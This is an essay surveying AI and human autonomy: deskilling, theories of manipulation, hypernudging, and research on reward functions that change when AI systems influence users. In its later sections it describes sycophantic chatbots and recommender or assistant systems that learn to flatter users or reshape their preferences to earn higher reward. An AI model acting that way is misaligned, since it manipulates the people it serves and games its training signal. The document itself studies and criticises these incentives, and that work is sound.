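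Good work done with AI can hide poor learning, which is one reason the question is hard to settle outside experiments. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, people's scores with AI overstated how well they would do alone afterwards. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes the same problem on an online mathematics platform. On supervised tests, students remembered less about the kinds of problem AI could solve after ChatGPT's release than before it. On unsupervised tests they seemed to remember more, probably because they were using AI during the test.

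Fan concludes that no finding so far supports a claim of harm or benefit to whole populations, which seems right. The trials do give reasonable support to a narrower claim, that people who let AI do the thinking while they are supposed to be learning often learn less. This is a more careful version of the practice argument's third premise, because it concerns who does the thinking, not just whether a machine is present.

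### Relying too much on a tool in use

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with suggestions from AI. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. Buijsman and colleagues cite a study in which consultants' problem-solving was 23% worse when a language model wrote the first draft of their report than when they wrote it themselves.

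Neither result shows that anyone lost a skill. The consultants might have done as well as ever the next day without the machine's help. The distinction matters because a warning or a reward for checking could cure automation bias quickly, while a lost skill takes retraining.

Someone who rarely checks a machine's work gets little practice at checking it, and over time may become less likely to see what needs checking. No one knows how often this happens. Bengio and colleagues say there is too little long-term evidence to distinguish short-term adjustments to a new tool from lasting changes in how people decide.

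### Skills people can afford to lose

Even a permanent loss of skill need not make a person less autonomous. Few sailors today can find their position from the stars, but satellite navigation lets them go where they like even when the sky is cloudy, and they can spend the years of training on something else. The loss of skill may be real. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people who had relied more on GPS had poorer spatial memory when they had to find their own way. But a driver with a bad sense of direction can still use her phone to reach the places she has chosen.

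Buijsman and colleagues accept this reply for coding and mental arithmetic. A programmer who can no longer write code alone may achieve more of her goals with AI than she ever did without it. They think losing autonomy in making decisions, or control over one's values, is a much bigger problem.

One way to explain the difference is to ask how people would discover a mistake. A sailor who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars will still notice if she arrives at the wrong harbour. But a man who has lost the ability to judge whether he should leave his job would need that same ability to tell whether an assistant's advice to stay was good.

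By this standard, coding may be a less clear-cut case than Buijsman and colleagues suppose. Anthropic, the AI company that presents Shen and Tamkin's trial as its own research, says people will still need the skills to catch errors and oversee AI when the stakes are high. A programmer who can't read code will notice some faults only after they cause damage. This would matter less if other tools could reliably check the code.

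The harm also depends on when a person needs the lost skill. Margondai and colleagues accept that people relearn a skill much faster than they first learned it, so most losses are reversible. But a pilot whose automation fails in flight has no time to relearn anything. Failing to master fractions harms a child more than forgetting them harms an adult, because children need some skills to learn others. Liu and colleagues point out that someone who has not mastered fractions cannot learn algebra.

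People have made alarming predictions about new tools before. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and later generations worried about printing and calculators. Margondai and colleagues answer that AI differs from these tools in three ways. It can take over judgement, whereas writing took over memory and calculators took over arithmetic. Companies often design it to keep people using it. And a personalised system learns more about its user while the user practises less.

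The point about judgement matters most to the practice argument because it explains why the sailor's case may not carry over. The other two points would be good reasons to distrust the companies that make AI even if nobody lost any skill.

### When dependence feels like a preference

Margondai and colleagues also propose that people who keep delegating a task retain most of their ability for some time, then reach a *surrender threshold* beyond which that ability deteriorates sharply and becomes hard to recover. In advanced cases, they suggest, people experience *preference inversion*, seeing their dependence as something they want rather than as a deficiency.

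Plenty of people prefer AI help for good reasons, so the theory needs a way to tell them apart from people in this state. Margondai and colleagues say that preference inversion requires all of the following:

- The person prefers to go on delegating.
- She can no longer do the task unaided to a set standard.
- She discounts or denies the loss.

A person delegates sensibly if she likes the arrangement and either could still do the task herself or accurately recognises what she has given up. Ruth likes her arrangement. To find out whether she could still choose well alone, or knows what she has given up, someone would have to take the assistant away for a while, see how well she chose, and ask her what she thought she had lost.

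The condition about discounting the loss is the hardest to apply. A sailor who doesn't care that she can't navigate by the stars discounts the loss in one sense, but she may be right that it doesn't matter. To count her indifference as a symptom, an observer would have to decide how much the skill is worth to her, which is open to the same charge of paternalism that Khader makes against substantive accounts of autonomy. The condition could instead cover only people who are wrong about the facts, such as a sailor who believes she could still navigate without GPS. That would avoid the charge, but it would leave out people who know what they can no longer do and have stopped caring.

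Preference inversion resembles an adaptive preference, except that the person adjusts to a loss of ability instead of a lack of options. Delegating decisions would have changed what the person wants, as with the agent that kept ordering chicken.

This theory has not yet been tested. Margondai and colleagues propose following similar people with and without AI over a long period, and having them work unaided from time to time. Ordinary loss of skill should make unaided performance decline fairly steadily, while their theory predicts little change at first and then a sharp drop. Researchers would have to examine each person's results separately, because sharp drops at different times could average out to a smooth line. Finding only steady declines would refute the idea of a threshold, while sharp drops would support it but would not show that people past the threshold come to prefer their dependence.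 Researchers would also have to ask those people what they wanted, and ask again after they had regained the skill.

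## What counts as manipulation by a machine

People can come to depend on an assistant, or pick up a taste from a video feed, without being manipulated. But if the feed manipulated the man who now prefers quarrels to cooking lessons, Raz could object to his new taste. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes Raz's view that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". This describes the damage but doesn't explain which influences cause it, and philosophers disagree about that.

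### Persuasion, coercion and hidden influence

The manager of the car dealership wants her staff to work longer hours and has so far tried an argument and overtime pay. If both fail, she might threaten to fire anyone who goes home on time. Susser and colleagues call this coercion, which they define, following the philosopher Allen Wood, as taking away all of a person's acceptable alternatives. *Rational persuasion* instead gives people reasons they can think over and leaves the choice to them.

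Now suppose the manager has no authority to fire anyone but makes the threat anyway. Her staff know that she is influencing them, but they are wrong about how, and they would probably go home if they knew the facts. She is manipulating them. She could also manipulate someone without lying. If a salesman still felt guilty about an unrelated mistake, she could casually bring it up just before asking him to stay late.

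In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulating people as "intentionally and covertly influencing their decision-making" by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if people are unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. Strictly speaking, only covertness is necessary. Exploiting a weakness is the usual means, and targeting a particular person's weaknesses makes the influence more effective.

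Susser and colleagues single out hidden influence because, unlike coercion, it displaces the person as the one who decides. A man with a gun to his head still understands his situation, weighs his options and knows afterwards why he gave in. He can even refuse, as some Germans did when the Nazis threatened to kill them unless they gave up their Jewish neighbours. Someone who knows about an influence can weigh it, but a manipulated person doesn't know there is anything to weigh or refuse. Susser and colleagues conclude only that coercion attacks autonomy in a different way, not that it is less bad.

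On their account, manipulation need not lead to a worse decision. They imagine a man who plans to spend the evening drinking martinis, though he agrees that he shouldn't. His friends know he worries about his weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where he will see them, and he decides not to drink. He has made a better choice by his own standards, but his friends have manipulated him. If they had paraded martinis in front of him instead, they would have tempted him into a worse choice without manipulating him, because he would have known what they were doing.

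### Nudges

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use *nudge* for any way of arranging a choice that predictably changes what people do without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives. A cafeteria can nudge its customers by putting the healthier food at eye level. Susser and colleagues consider this placement plausibly manipulative, because it exploits a bias and is meant to work without the customers noticing. They don't object to nutrition labels, which help people think about what they are buying. They also think a manipulative nudge may still be justified if it does enough good.

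A feed has to put some video at the top, but this doesn't excuse whatever video its owner chooses. Defenders of nudges often point out that every choice has to be arranged somehow. A surgeon, for example, has to mention either the 90% survival rate or the 10% death rate first, and patients are more likely to agree to the operation if they hear about survival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a man travelling to a job interview on a crowded subway. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door on purpose.

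Sunstein doubts that hiddenness can distinguish manipulation from nudges, because it is unclear what must be disclosed. For example, it is unclear whether a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that it need not, as long as people's ordinary assumptions are correct. Smokers can guess that health officials want to put them off smoking. But if the alcohol lobby had bribed the officials to turn smokers into drinkers, the pictures would be manipulative.

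This answer is harder to apply to software, because users' ordinary assumptions about it are less settled. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that people may not know how a system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or even that it is running. It is unclear which kinds of ignorance make the system's influence covert.

### Open guilt trips and careless influence

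In *(Online) manipulation* (2021), Michael Klenk argues that manipulation need not be hidden. In one example, borrowed from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York that her father, Mike, thinks is too dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that he and her mother will be "sick with fear" if she goes, knowing that this will make her feel extremely guilty, and she cancels. In Klenk's digital example, Zaire works in online marketing and knows exactly why she sees more and more adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her plan not to have children.

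Susser and colleagues answer such cases by saying that Mike coerced Janice if she could not resist the guilt, and that if she could have resisted, he persuaded her with a bad reason. They also suspect that people who seem to manipulate openly have usually tried to hide what they are doing and failed. But Mike isn't trying to hide anything, and most people would be surprised to hear that a guilt trip is either coercion or persuasion.

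Klenk's other objection is that if manipulation has to stay hidden, whether it occurs depends on how alert the target is. On that view, a car salesman who plays on a customer's pride has not manipulated her if she sees what he is doing. Klenk fears that this makes victims responsible for preventing manipulation, and that governments will prefer teaching the public to spot tricks over regulating the people who use them. This worry is weaker than it looks, because Susser and colleagues also define *manipulative practices* as strategies that a reasonable person would expect to result in manipulation. A government could ban those practices whether or not they worked on a particular customer.

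Klenk's own view is that manipulation is *careless influence*. Someone acts manipulatively if and only if both of these are true:

- He uses some method to get another person to do, think or feel something.
- He disregards whether that method reveals to the other person any reasons she may have to do, think or feel it.

By this standard, a meditation app's reminders are manipulative if its designers only wanted people to use the app more and would have sent the reminders whether or not they showed users a reason to meditate. They are not manipulative if the designers chose them to show users such a reason.

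The definition is broad enough to cover parents, who often get small children to do things without giving them reasons, and most sellers, who care more about the sale than about the buyer's reasons. Klenk accepts that these people act manipulatively, because he doesn't think manipulation is wrong by definition. But then calling something manipulation is no longer much of a criticism.

### Trickery and subverted choice

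Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery. On his account, beliefs, desires and emotions have standards. A belief should be true, for example, and an emotion should fit the situation. Manipulating people means trying to make their mental states fall short of these standards. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago does this by giving Othello false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this account the most influential one but goes on to reject it.

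Noggle's account explains how people can manipulate others by telling the truth. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a friend about recent plane crashes to keep him from boarding a flight. The crashes are real, but the friend becomes more frightened than the facts warrant.

Nagging is harder for Noggle to explain, because a parent who gives in to a nagging teenager may have no false beliefs or unsuitable feelings. In 2025 he extended the theory to count giving in against one's own better judgement as a kind of mistake. Another problem is that his 1996 account judges mental states by the influencer's own standards. An advertiser who sincerely believed that girls with bad skin should feel worthless would not be manipulating them by encouraging the feeling. The philosopher Jason Hanna avoids this problem by asking whether the mental state is faulty, whatever the influencer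 thinks.

Wood compares manipulation to steering a car that is already moving under its own power. In his view, it gets around or subverts people's rational decision-making and disrupts "the ways of choosing that they themselves would critically endorse" if they thought clearly and without error. Manipulation doesn't require secrecy. Wood argues that manipulative advertising often deceives nobody, which he finds "more appalling than reassuring".

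The obvious objection is that many non-rational influences are harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of dressing up for a job interview, although one smart outfit is little evidence of what someone is usually like. Wood could reply that employers expect this and would not object to it on reflection. But his account then relies on what people would endorse, and the experiment with the switched photographs gives reason to doubt such endorsements.

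### The accounts applied to four cases

The accounts are easier to compare on particular cases. In 2017, an Australian newspaper reported, based on a leaked Facebook document, that the company could tell when teenagers as young as 14 felt "stressed", "useless" or like a failure, and that advertisers could target them at those moments. Facebook denied offering tools to target adverts this way. Suppose a company does show a girl an advert for skin cream when it detects that she feels worthless.

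Another case is a default setting in Uber's driver app. The app lined up the next ride before the current one ended, so drivers had to act to stop. They could turn this feature off, but it came back on after breaks.

In the third case, a woman tells a chatbot that she wants to leave her job and open a café, and it praises the plan far more than it deserves. This is an example of *sycophancy*, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Suppose the company trained the chatbot to win users' approval, but nobody there decided to make it flatter them.

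In the last case, the company running the viewer's feed wanted him to watch for longer, but nobody planned to make him enjoy quarrels.

| Case | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Careless influence (Klenk) | Trickery (Noggle) | Subverted choice (Wood) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advert timed to a girl's low mood | Yes | Yes, if the advertiser cared only about the sale | Yes, if the advertiser wants her to feel a need it knows to be unfounded | Yes |
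| Next ride lined up by default | Probably not, because drivers can see it | Yes, if Uber cared only about keeping them on the road | Only if drivers accept against their better judgement | Yes, if it works by leaving them too little time to decide |
| Flattering chatbot | Only if someone intended to hide the influence | Yes, if the company wanted her approval and did not care whether the praise told her anything | Only if someone wanted her to overrate her plan | Yes, if the praise gets around her judgement |
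| Feed that nobody meant to be manipulative | No | Yes, if the company wanted his time and did not care whether he had reason to watch | No | Only if he would reject this way of choosing on clear reflection |

Susser and colleagues themselves discuss the advert and the queue, and they call the advert manipulative "beyond any doubt". The other entries apply each definition to the case. The advert is the easiest case to condemn, so a lawmaker could restrict such adverts without first choosing a theory of manipulation.

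Small changes to a practice can alter whether it counts as manipulation. Uber also told drivers who tried to stop working that they were close to earning an arbitrary total, such as $330. Susser and colleagues judge that these messages were not manipulative, because they were neither hidden nor significantly targeted. They would worry if the company secretly set the targets to match the bills a driver had to pay.

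The chatbot is a difficult case for their account because the woman can read every word of its praise. But she can't see that it would have praised almost any plan. People who ask for an opinion usually assume that the answer depends on what they have shown. The flattery exploits that assumption, so it is hidden in the same sense as the bribe behind the cigarette warnings. Whether it counts as manipulation then depends on whether manipulation requires someone to intend it.

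Klenk's account can be used to condemn all four, so it helps little in deciding which deserves attention first. Barnhill has suggested that for many practical purposes people don't need to agree on a definition, and can instead identify the feature that made someone complain of manipulation and ask whether it is a problem. In the advert that feature is the use of a child's misery, and in Uber's queue it is the lack of time to decide.

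### Whether a machine without intentions can manipulate

Prunkl distinguishes AI systems that act as tools from those that act as agents. A tool carries out a method that people have chosen. In 2014, for example, Kramer and colleagues published an experiment in which they filled some Facebook users' feeds with mostly negative posts from friends and others' with mostly positive ones. The users' own posts then became more negative or more positive. The software only let the researchers do this to many people at once.

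A system acts as an agent, in Prunkl's sense, when it finds its own method. She takes an example from El Mhamdi and colleagues, who imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow lane where overtaking is impossible. Adam, in the front car, brakes whenever the speed makes him nervous, which slows down Beatrix in the car behind. But he doesn't brake when her car is very close, because he is afraid it will hit him. If developers train Beatrix's car to arrive as quickly as it safely can, it could learn to tailgate Adam, even though nobody told it to frighten him.

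Prunkl describes this as coercion, which seems right, because Adam knows why he isn't braking and the car has left him no acceptable alternative. The example shows that a machine could discover a way to control someone, but not that it could manipulate him. To manipulate Adam, the car would have to learn, for example, to flash its lights in a way that he mistook for a sign that the road ahead was clear.

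Many real systems act as both tools and agents. YouTube set its recommender to maximize the time people spent watching, and according to Prunkl, the software itself found that increasingly extreme videos would do this. She thinks the programmers probably didn't intend this result, but that the company tolerated it to keep people on the platform.

One way to deal with such cases is to look for intention in the people behind the system. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that an AI system can have an intention to manipulate through its designer's intention. It also suggests that "intention" could cover harm that someone should have foreseen, as in the law of negligence. The philosopher Marcia Baron similarly argues that human manipulators need only pursue an aim and be reckless about how they achieve it. A company could manipulate the viewer in this sense without planning to. Carroll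 and colleagues note that platforms have had to push angry posts and clickbait down in their rankings. A company that has seen its software favour such material has good reason to expect it to happen again.

Another approach gives the machine an intention of its own, in a limited sense. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This doesn't require consciousness, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) stresses that it doesn't require humanlike reasoning either. Henry Ashton, one of Carroll's co-authors, proposed a more exact test, under which a system intends a result if:

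- it could have acted differently;
- it can observe whether the result happens;
- it foresees that its action will cause the result;
- the result benefits the system.

Under this test, the viewer's feed could count as intending to keep him watching. It could have shown him a cooking lesson, it records how long he watches, it predicts that a quarrel will hold him longer, and it scores higher if he stays. But a simple recommender doesn't measure his tastes or predict how they will change, so it would not intend to change them, much as a shopkeeper who sells a man cigarettes every day may intend only the sales. A system that planned months ahead could intend to change his tastes as well as keep him watching.

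Such intentions are hard to detect because outsiders usually can't see what a system predicts. Carroll and colleagues suggest checking whether the system adapts. If quarrels stopped holding the viewer's attention and the feed switched to something else that did, this would be evidence that it had shown him quarrels to hold his attention rather than by chance.

We could also drop intention from the definition and count any covert, harmful influence that a system's training rewards. Carroll and colleagues think this would include too much, because a system trying things at random might influence someone harmfully once and never do it again. Dropping the requirement of harm as well would be worse, because the definition could then count a program that chooses the order of maths exercises, which is supposed to change what students believe.

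Susser and colleagues require intention because people expect accidents to influence them but don't expect secret meddling. People assume that they aren't living in *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who doesn't know that his whole life is a television programme. This is a good reason not to count the weather as manipulation, but it also seems to be a reason to count the viewer's feed. Software that tries clip after clip on him and keeps whatever works is more like Truman's producers than like the weather. Counting a machine's search for ways to influence people as meddling, while holding the company responsible for it, would fit their reasoning better. Carroll and colleagues likewise insist that talk of a machine's intentions does not excuse its designers.

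Klenk raises the opposite possibility, that machines can hardly avoid manipulating people. To influence someone without being careless, a machine would have to aim to reveal reasons, and in 2021 he doubted that most AI systems could even understand causes. That doubt still fits software that only predicts clicks. It is much less convincing for current language models, which can explain why a kettle suits a buyer and change their advice when she objects. But a model's training may not make it aim to reveal reasons, even if it can give them, as the flattering chatbot shows.

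### Hypernudging

The legal scholar Karen Yeung uses the term *hypernudging* for a kind of nudging that software makes possible. As Danaher explains it, a hypernudge works below conscious awareness, adapts to each user and keeps changing as the software learns. A cafeteria, by contrast, nudges everyone in the same way and rarely rearranges its shelves. A food app could detect that a customer buys cake on afternoons when his meetings run late, show him cake at those times and try a different picture whenever he ignored it.

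The software can use patterns in the behaviour of millions of other people as well as the user's own, and these may reveal weaknesses the user has never noticed. The legal scholar Ryan Calo warns that companies will be able "to create suckers, rather than waiting for one to be born".

Hypernudging weakens a common defence of ordinary nudges. Thaler and Sunstein say that nudges leave people free because people can notice and reject them. A customer can learn that the cafeteria puts fruit at eye level and still choose cake. It is much harder for him to learn how an app influences him if it changes its approach every time he resists and behaves differently for everyone he might ask. But an influence that is hard to notice isn't necessarily strong, and experiments are needed to measure how much such targeting changes what people do.

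### The objection that nothing is new

Churches, states and advertisers shaped what people wanted long before computers existed. Hidden influence isn't new either. In 1957 the journalist Vance Packard accused advertisers of using psychology to exploit people's "hidden weaknesses and frailties". A sceptic could say that recommender systems and chatbots are just new tools for doing the same thing.

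Danaher adds that critics of a new technology often consider its risks but overlook those that already exist without it. People are born into factions they didn't choose, and others try to convert them to ideologies all their lives. Software could replace some of these influences or help people resist them, for instance by giving them information that makes them question an inherited habit. He therefore thinks critics must show that machines differ in their effects as well as their methods, and he considers three ways the effects might differ.

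As with small delegated choices, he finds a real difference in the speed and scale of software, which he thinks overwhelm people's natural resistance. This is plausible, but he doesn't offer measurements to support it.

Danaher is less worried about the concentration of power in a few technology companies, though he accepts that it may increase economic and political inequality. He thinks a typical European today has more options and lives among more competing powers than Europeans did under the Catholic Church.

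The comparison measures how much influence the Church had, but not what kind. A parishioner generally knew what his priest wanted him to believe and what might happen if he refused. By Susser and colleagues' definitions, much of the Church's influence was therefore persuasion or coercion. The coercion could be far harsher than anything a feed does. So the Church may have restricted people's autonomy more than technology companies do and still have manipulated them less.

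Danaher reaches no firm conclusion about personalisation, because a tool could adapt either to the preferences its user endorses on reflection or to her impulses. He also thinks people may exaggerate how personal these tools are, since the tools mostly rely on statistical patterns in data about large groups.

His most interesting worry about personalisation is that it isolates people. People under the same master can recognise what they have in common and resist together. Girls who see the same skin-cream advert in a magazine can laugh or complain about it together. A girl who sees one on her phone because software has detected that she feels worthless may not know that her friends saw something different, or that the advert came that night for a reason.

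## Why a system trained to satisfy people may change what they want

The company behind the viewer's feed trained its software to keep him watching, which sounds much like training it to please him. Software can please someone either by finding what he already wants or by changing him until he wants what it offers, and training that counts only good reactions rewards both.

### The fox and the grapes

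Long before recommender systems existed, philosophers wrote about people who come to want what they can get. In Jon Elster's best-known example, a hungry fox can't reach a bunch of grapes and decides that he doesn't want them after all. Elster thinks this adaptive preference isn't autonomous, although nobody forced or deceived the fox. Amartya Sen and Natalie Stoljar have described a more serious version, in which people come to embrace the oppressive conditions or norms they live under. If satisfaction were all that mattered, a society could do as well by teaching people to expect little as by giving them more.

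Not everyone thinks adaptation is a failure of autonomy. The philosopher Donald Bruckner has defended adaptive preferences, and many of them do look reasonable. A runner with ruined knees who comes to love swimming has adapted to her options, but it would be odd to say that this love isn't her own. One difference between her and Aesop's fox, who calls the grapes he can't reach sour, may be that she can still admit that running was good and that she lost it.

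Some filtering is unavoidable online, and some adaptation probably is too, so Prunkl asks when adaptation undermines autonomy. She cites experiments by Adomavicius and colleagues in which an algorithm's recommendations significantly changed how people rated videos, though a changed rating need not mean a lasting change of taste. Her main example is a member of an ethnic minority in the United States whose feeds constantly show her products, videos and songs that reflect white majority culture. This person may feel alienated, or her preferences and her view of herself may shift.

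Prunkl applies Christman's test to this case and argues that the filtering distorts the woman's reflection, because she usually can't see what it leaves out. If so, her contentment with her feed doesn't show that her new preferences are her own.

This argument may apply too broadly. A farmer in 1800 who never left his village couldn't see the options he was missing either, and few people would conclude that none of his wants were his own. The argument is more convincing if it also matters how easily someone could remove the limit. Nobody could have shown the farmer the rest of the world, but a platform could change a few lines of code to show its users what it filters out.

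### Which self should judge a change

A rule against changing people's preferences would also forbid changes that people welcome. Someone who sees a therapist about a fear of flying hopes to lose the urge to avoid planes, and a good music teacher helps students enjoy pieces that once bored them. Any account of legitimate preference change has to allow for therapy and education without allowing every change a feed makes to its viewers' preferences.

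L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein suggest that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. The change in the viewer would pass this test, since he is glad to like quarrels, but so would a change made by a sufficiently skilful hypnotist. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) reports Richard Pettigrew's objection that an illegitimate nudge can itself produce the approval. He proposed requiring that people judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it.

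Pettigrew's condition works well for therapy. It would probably rule out the feed's effect on the man who opened the app to learn to cook, because he would not have agreed to lose interest in cooking. It is less suited to education. A fourteen-year-old whose school makes him read novels may resent it at the time and be grateful at thirty, and most people don't think his earlier objection settles the matter. There may be no neutral standpoint from which to choose between his earlier and later views. Derek Parfit argued that people can only evaluate their lives from some particular time, with whatever preferences they have then.

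Carroll and colleagues imagine an AI assistant facing this problem. Alice has health problems, so she asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Whatever the assistant does, it will go against one of her requests. Suppose its developers had trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and it learned during training that soothing her worries about her health worked better than urging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

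### A reward function that can change

Developers often model such a system's task as a *Markov decision process*. It consists of the states the world can be in (S), the actions the system can take (A), the probability that an action leads from one state to another (T), and a reward function (R) that scores each step. The system must find the *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score over a number of steps called the *horizon* (H). The reward function stays the same throughout.

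Carroll and colleagues let it change. Their *dynamic reward Markov decision process* has the form ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩, where Θ (capital theta) is the set of *cognitive states* the person could be in. A cognitive state, θ, includes anything that affects how the person judges what the system does, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. This alters the usual model in two places:

- The score R(s, a, s′) for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′ becomes R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same step can earn different scores from the same person at different times.
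- The probability T(s′ | s, a) becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so an action can change the person as well as the world.

In the ordinary model, the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. When a person's reward function can change, a policy that is best under one of their reward functions may be bad under another. Carroll and colleagues call a case *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. Someone then has to decide which of those reward functions should count.

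Their main example is Bob, whose feed can push conspiracy videos at him or do nothing. A push makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and if the system then does nothing, he goes back to his old self. Bob as he starts out scores a push at −100 and being left alone at +10. Bob the conspiracy theorist scores a push at +100 and being left alone at −100. (The scores for doing nothing come from an appendix, where Carroll and colleagues give them for another example with the same mathematical structure.)

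Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives at the time, as a recommender system does when it counts clicks. Bob gives the first push −100 and each of the other H − 1 pushes 100, so always pushing totals −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100(H − 2). Never pushing totals 10H.

| Horizon (H) | Always push: 100(H − 2) | Never push: 10H |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

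Compared with leaving Bob alone, the first push loses 110 points and each later one gains 90, so the system comes out ahead after three pushes. Designers with no interest in conspiracy theories can therefore give the system a reason to push Bob just by rewarding it for his reactions over three or more steps.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a simple model in which a person can switch from one reward function to another but cannot switch back. If the long-run average score is higher after the switch than it could be without it, the best-scoring policy over a long enough horizon will always change the person.

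### Is Bob worse off?

Carroll and colleagues argue that even if Bob enjoys the videos a great deal, it doesn't follow that the system has done him a favour. That conclusion assumes that his two selves score on the same scale and that their scores can be added up over time, and philosophers dispute both assumptions.

A better reply is that the example has the original Bob give the video the wrong score. If one video will change him for the next nine steps, he should rate it much lower than −100. Over ten steps, any score below −800 would be enough to make the system leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting. If the original Bob may lower his score to get his way, the converted Bob may raise his, and each could keep responding to the other without end. That comparison seems hasty, because a man who knows that a video will transform him has an honest reason to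 rate it very low. But a feed records how he reacts to one clip, not how he feels about the next ten steps, so it would miss his strongest objection even if he had one.

In another example, the person's earlier and later selves agree. At first, the person gives each step 5 points if the system leaves them alone and 0 if it influences them. After being influenced, they give 25 and 20. Both selves prefer to be left alone, by the same margin. Yet over ten steps, a system that influences the person in every step but the last collects 185 points, while one that never does collects 50. The total is higher because influence makes the person score both options higher.

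An example in the appendix has the same scores as Bob's but is about Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged while she is tired, but once she has energy she favours nudges, even for the times when she is tired. Many people would let the trainer nudge Diana but would not let the feed convert Bob. A rule based only on the scores can't give both answers, because the scores are identical. One change must be more acceptable for some other reason, such as whether Diana agreed to the nudges in advance or whether the videos deceived Bob.

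### First preferences and short horizons

A system scored by the preferences a person had at the start gains nothing from making him easier to please, but it may keep him from changing. This scoring protects Bob if the system learns his preferences before he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If he is already one by then, the system will keep pushing the videos, and if he later lost interest by chance, it would push him back. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. In their more realistic example, a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie likes while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then encourages them even if he would have come to question them on his own. Asking him again later may not help, because by then the chatbot has kept his preferences as they were.

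Scoring an assistant by a person's initial preferences can even drive the person away from those preferences. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will urge him to write. He becomes a poet and hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it is scored only by what he wanted before he tried it.

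Another remedy is to shorten the horizon. A system that plans only one or two steps ahead has no incentive to convert Bob, and some changes take too many steps for it to bring about. But a short horizon can favor clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click immediately and later leaves the reader disillusioned with the site's recommendations, a loss that a system with a one-step horizon doesn't take into account. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this. A longer horizon could in turn make it worthwhile to encourage addiction, which takes time to develop and yields rewards later.

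It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is optimizing. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose one video at a time, but it chose each according to how much it would add to the whole session's watching time, which also depended on everything the viewer watched next. Carroll and colleagues argue that if a company keeps retraining such a system on the results of the system's own choices, it will tend towards the policy that a system with a long horizon would have found.

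### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers could give a system. The table applies each to Bob over at least three steps, assuming he starts as his old self unless otherwise noted.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What happens to Bob | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | The system converts him | It rewards any change that raises later scores |
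| Final reward | The person's at the end | The system converts him | It ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It leaves him alone, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one | It can lock preferences in, or make the person miserable in pursuit of an old goal |
| Natural shifts reward | The person's as it would have developed without the system | It leaves him alone | It gives up on helping people improve on that development, and can still push them away from it |
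| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system may not alter how preferences develop | It leaves him alone | It rules out welcome changes and often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | It leaves him alone, but pushes if he is already a conspiracy theorist | It allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | That of one self the designers consider correct | It depends which Bob they choose | Somebody has to choose, and serving that self can still change the person |
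| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | It leaves him alone | It may permit only inaction |

The usual way of training chatbots, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), resembles two of these. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind people preferred. RLHF resembles final reward because raters judge an answer after reading it, so the model can score well by flattering them, sounding authoritative, or hiding information. It also resembles myopic reward because it usually rewards one reply at a time.

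ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. "UD" stands for *unambiguous desirability*, which requires every self the person could become to rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other passing policy would be better for one self without being worse for another. This extends Pettigrew's before-and-after condition to all the selves a system could bring about.

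The objective works when those selves agree about something. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, but the present self and both future selves think that staying stuck would be worst, so the system may encourage either career. Bob's original self, however, gives any push −100 and inaction +10, so he vetoes every push. Tired Diana also vetoes the nudges. Doing nothing always passes because options are judged against it, and in Bob's and Diana's cases it is the only option that passes.

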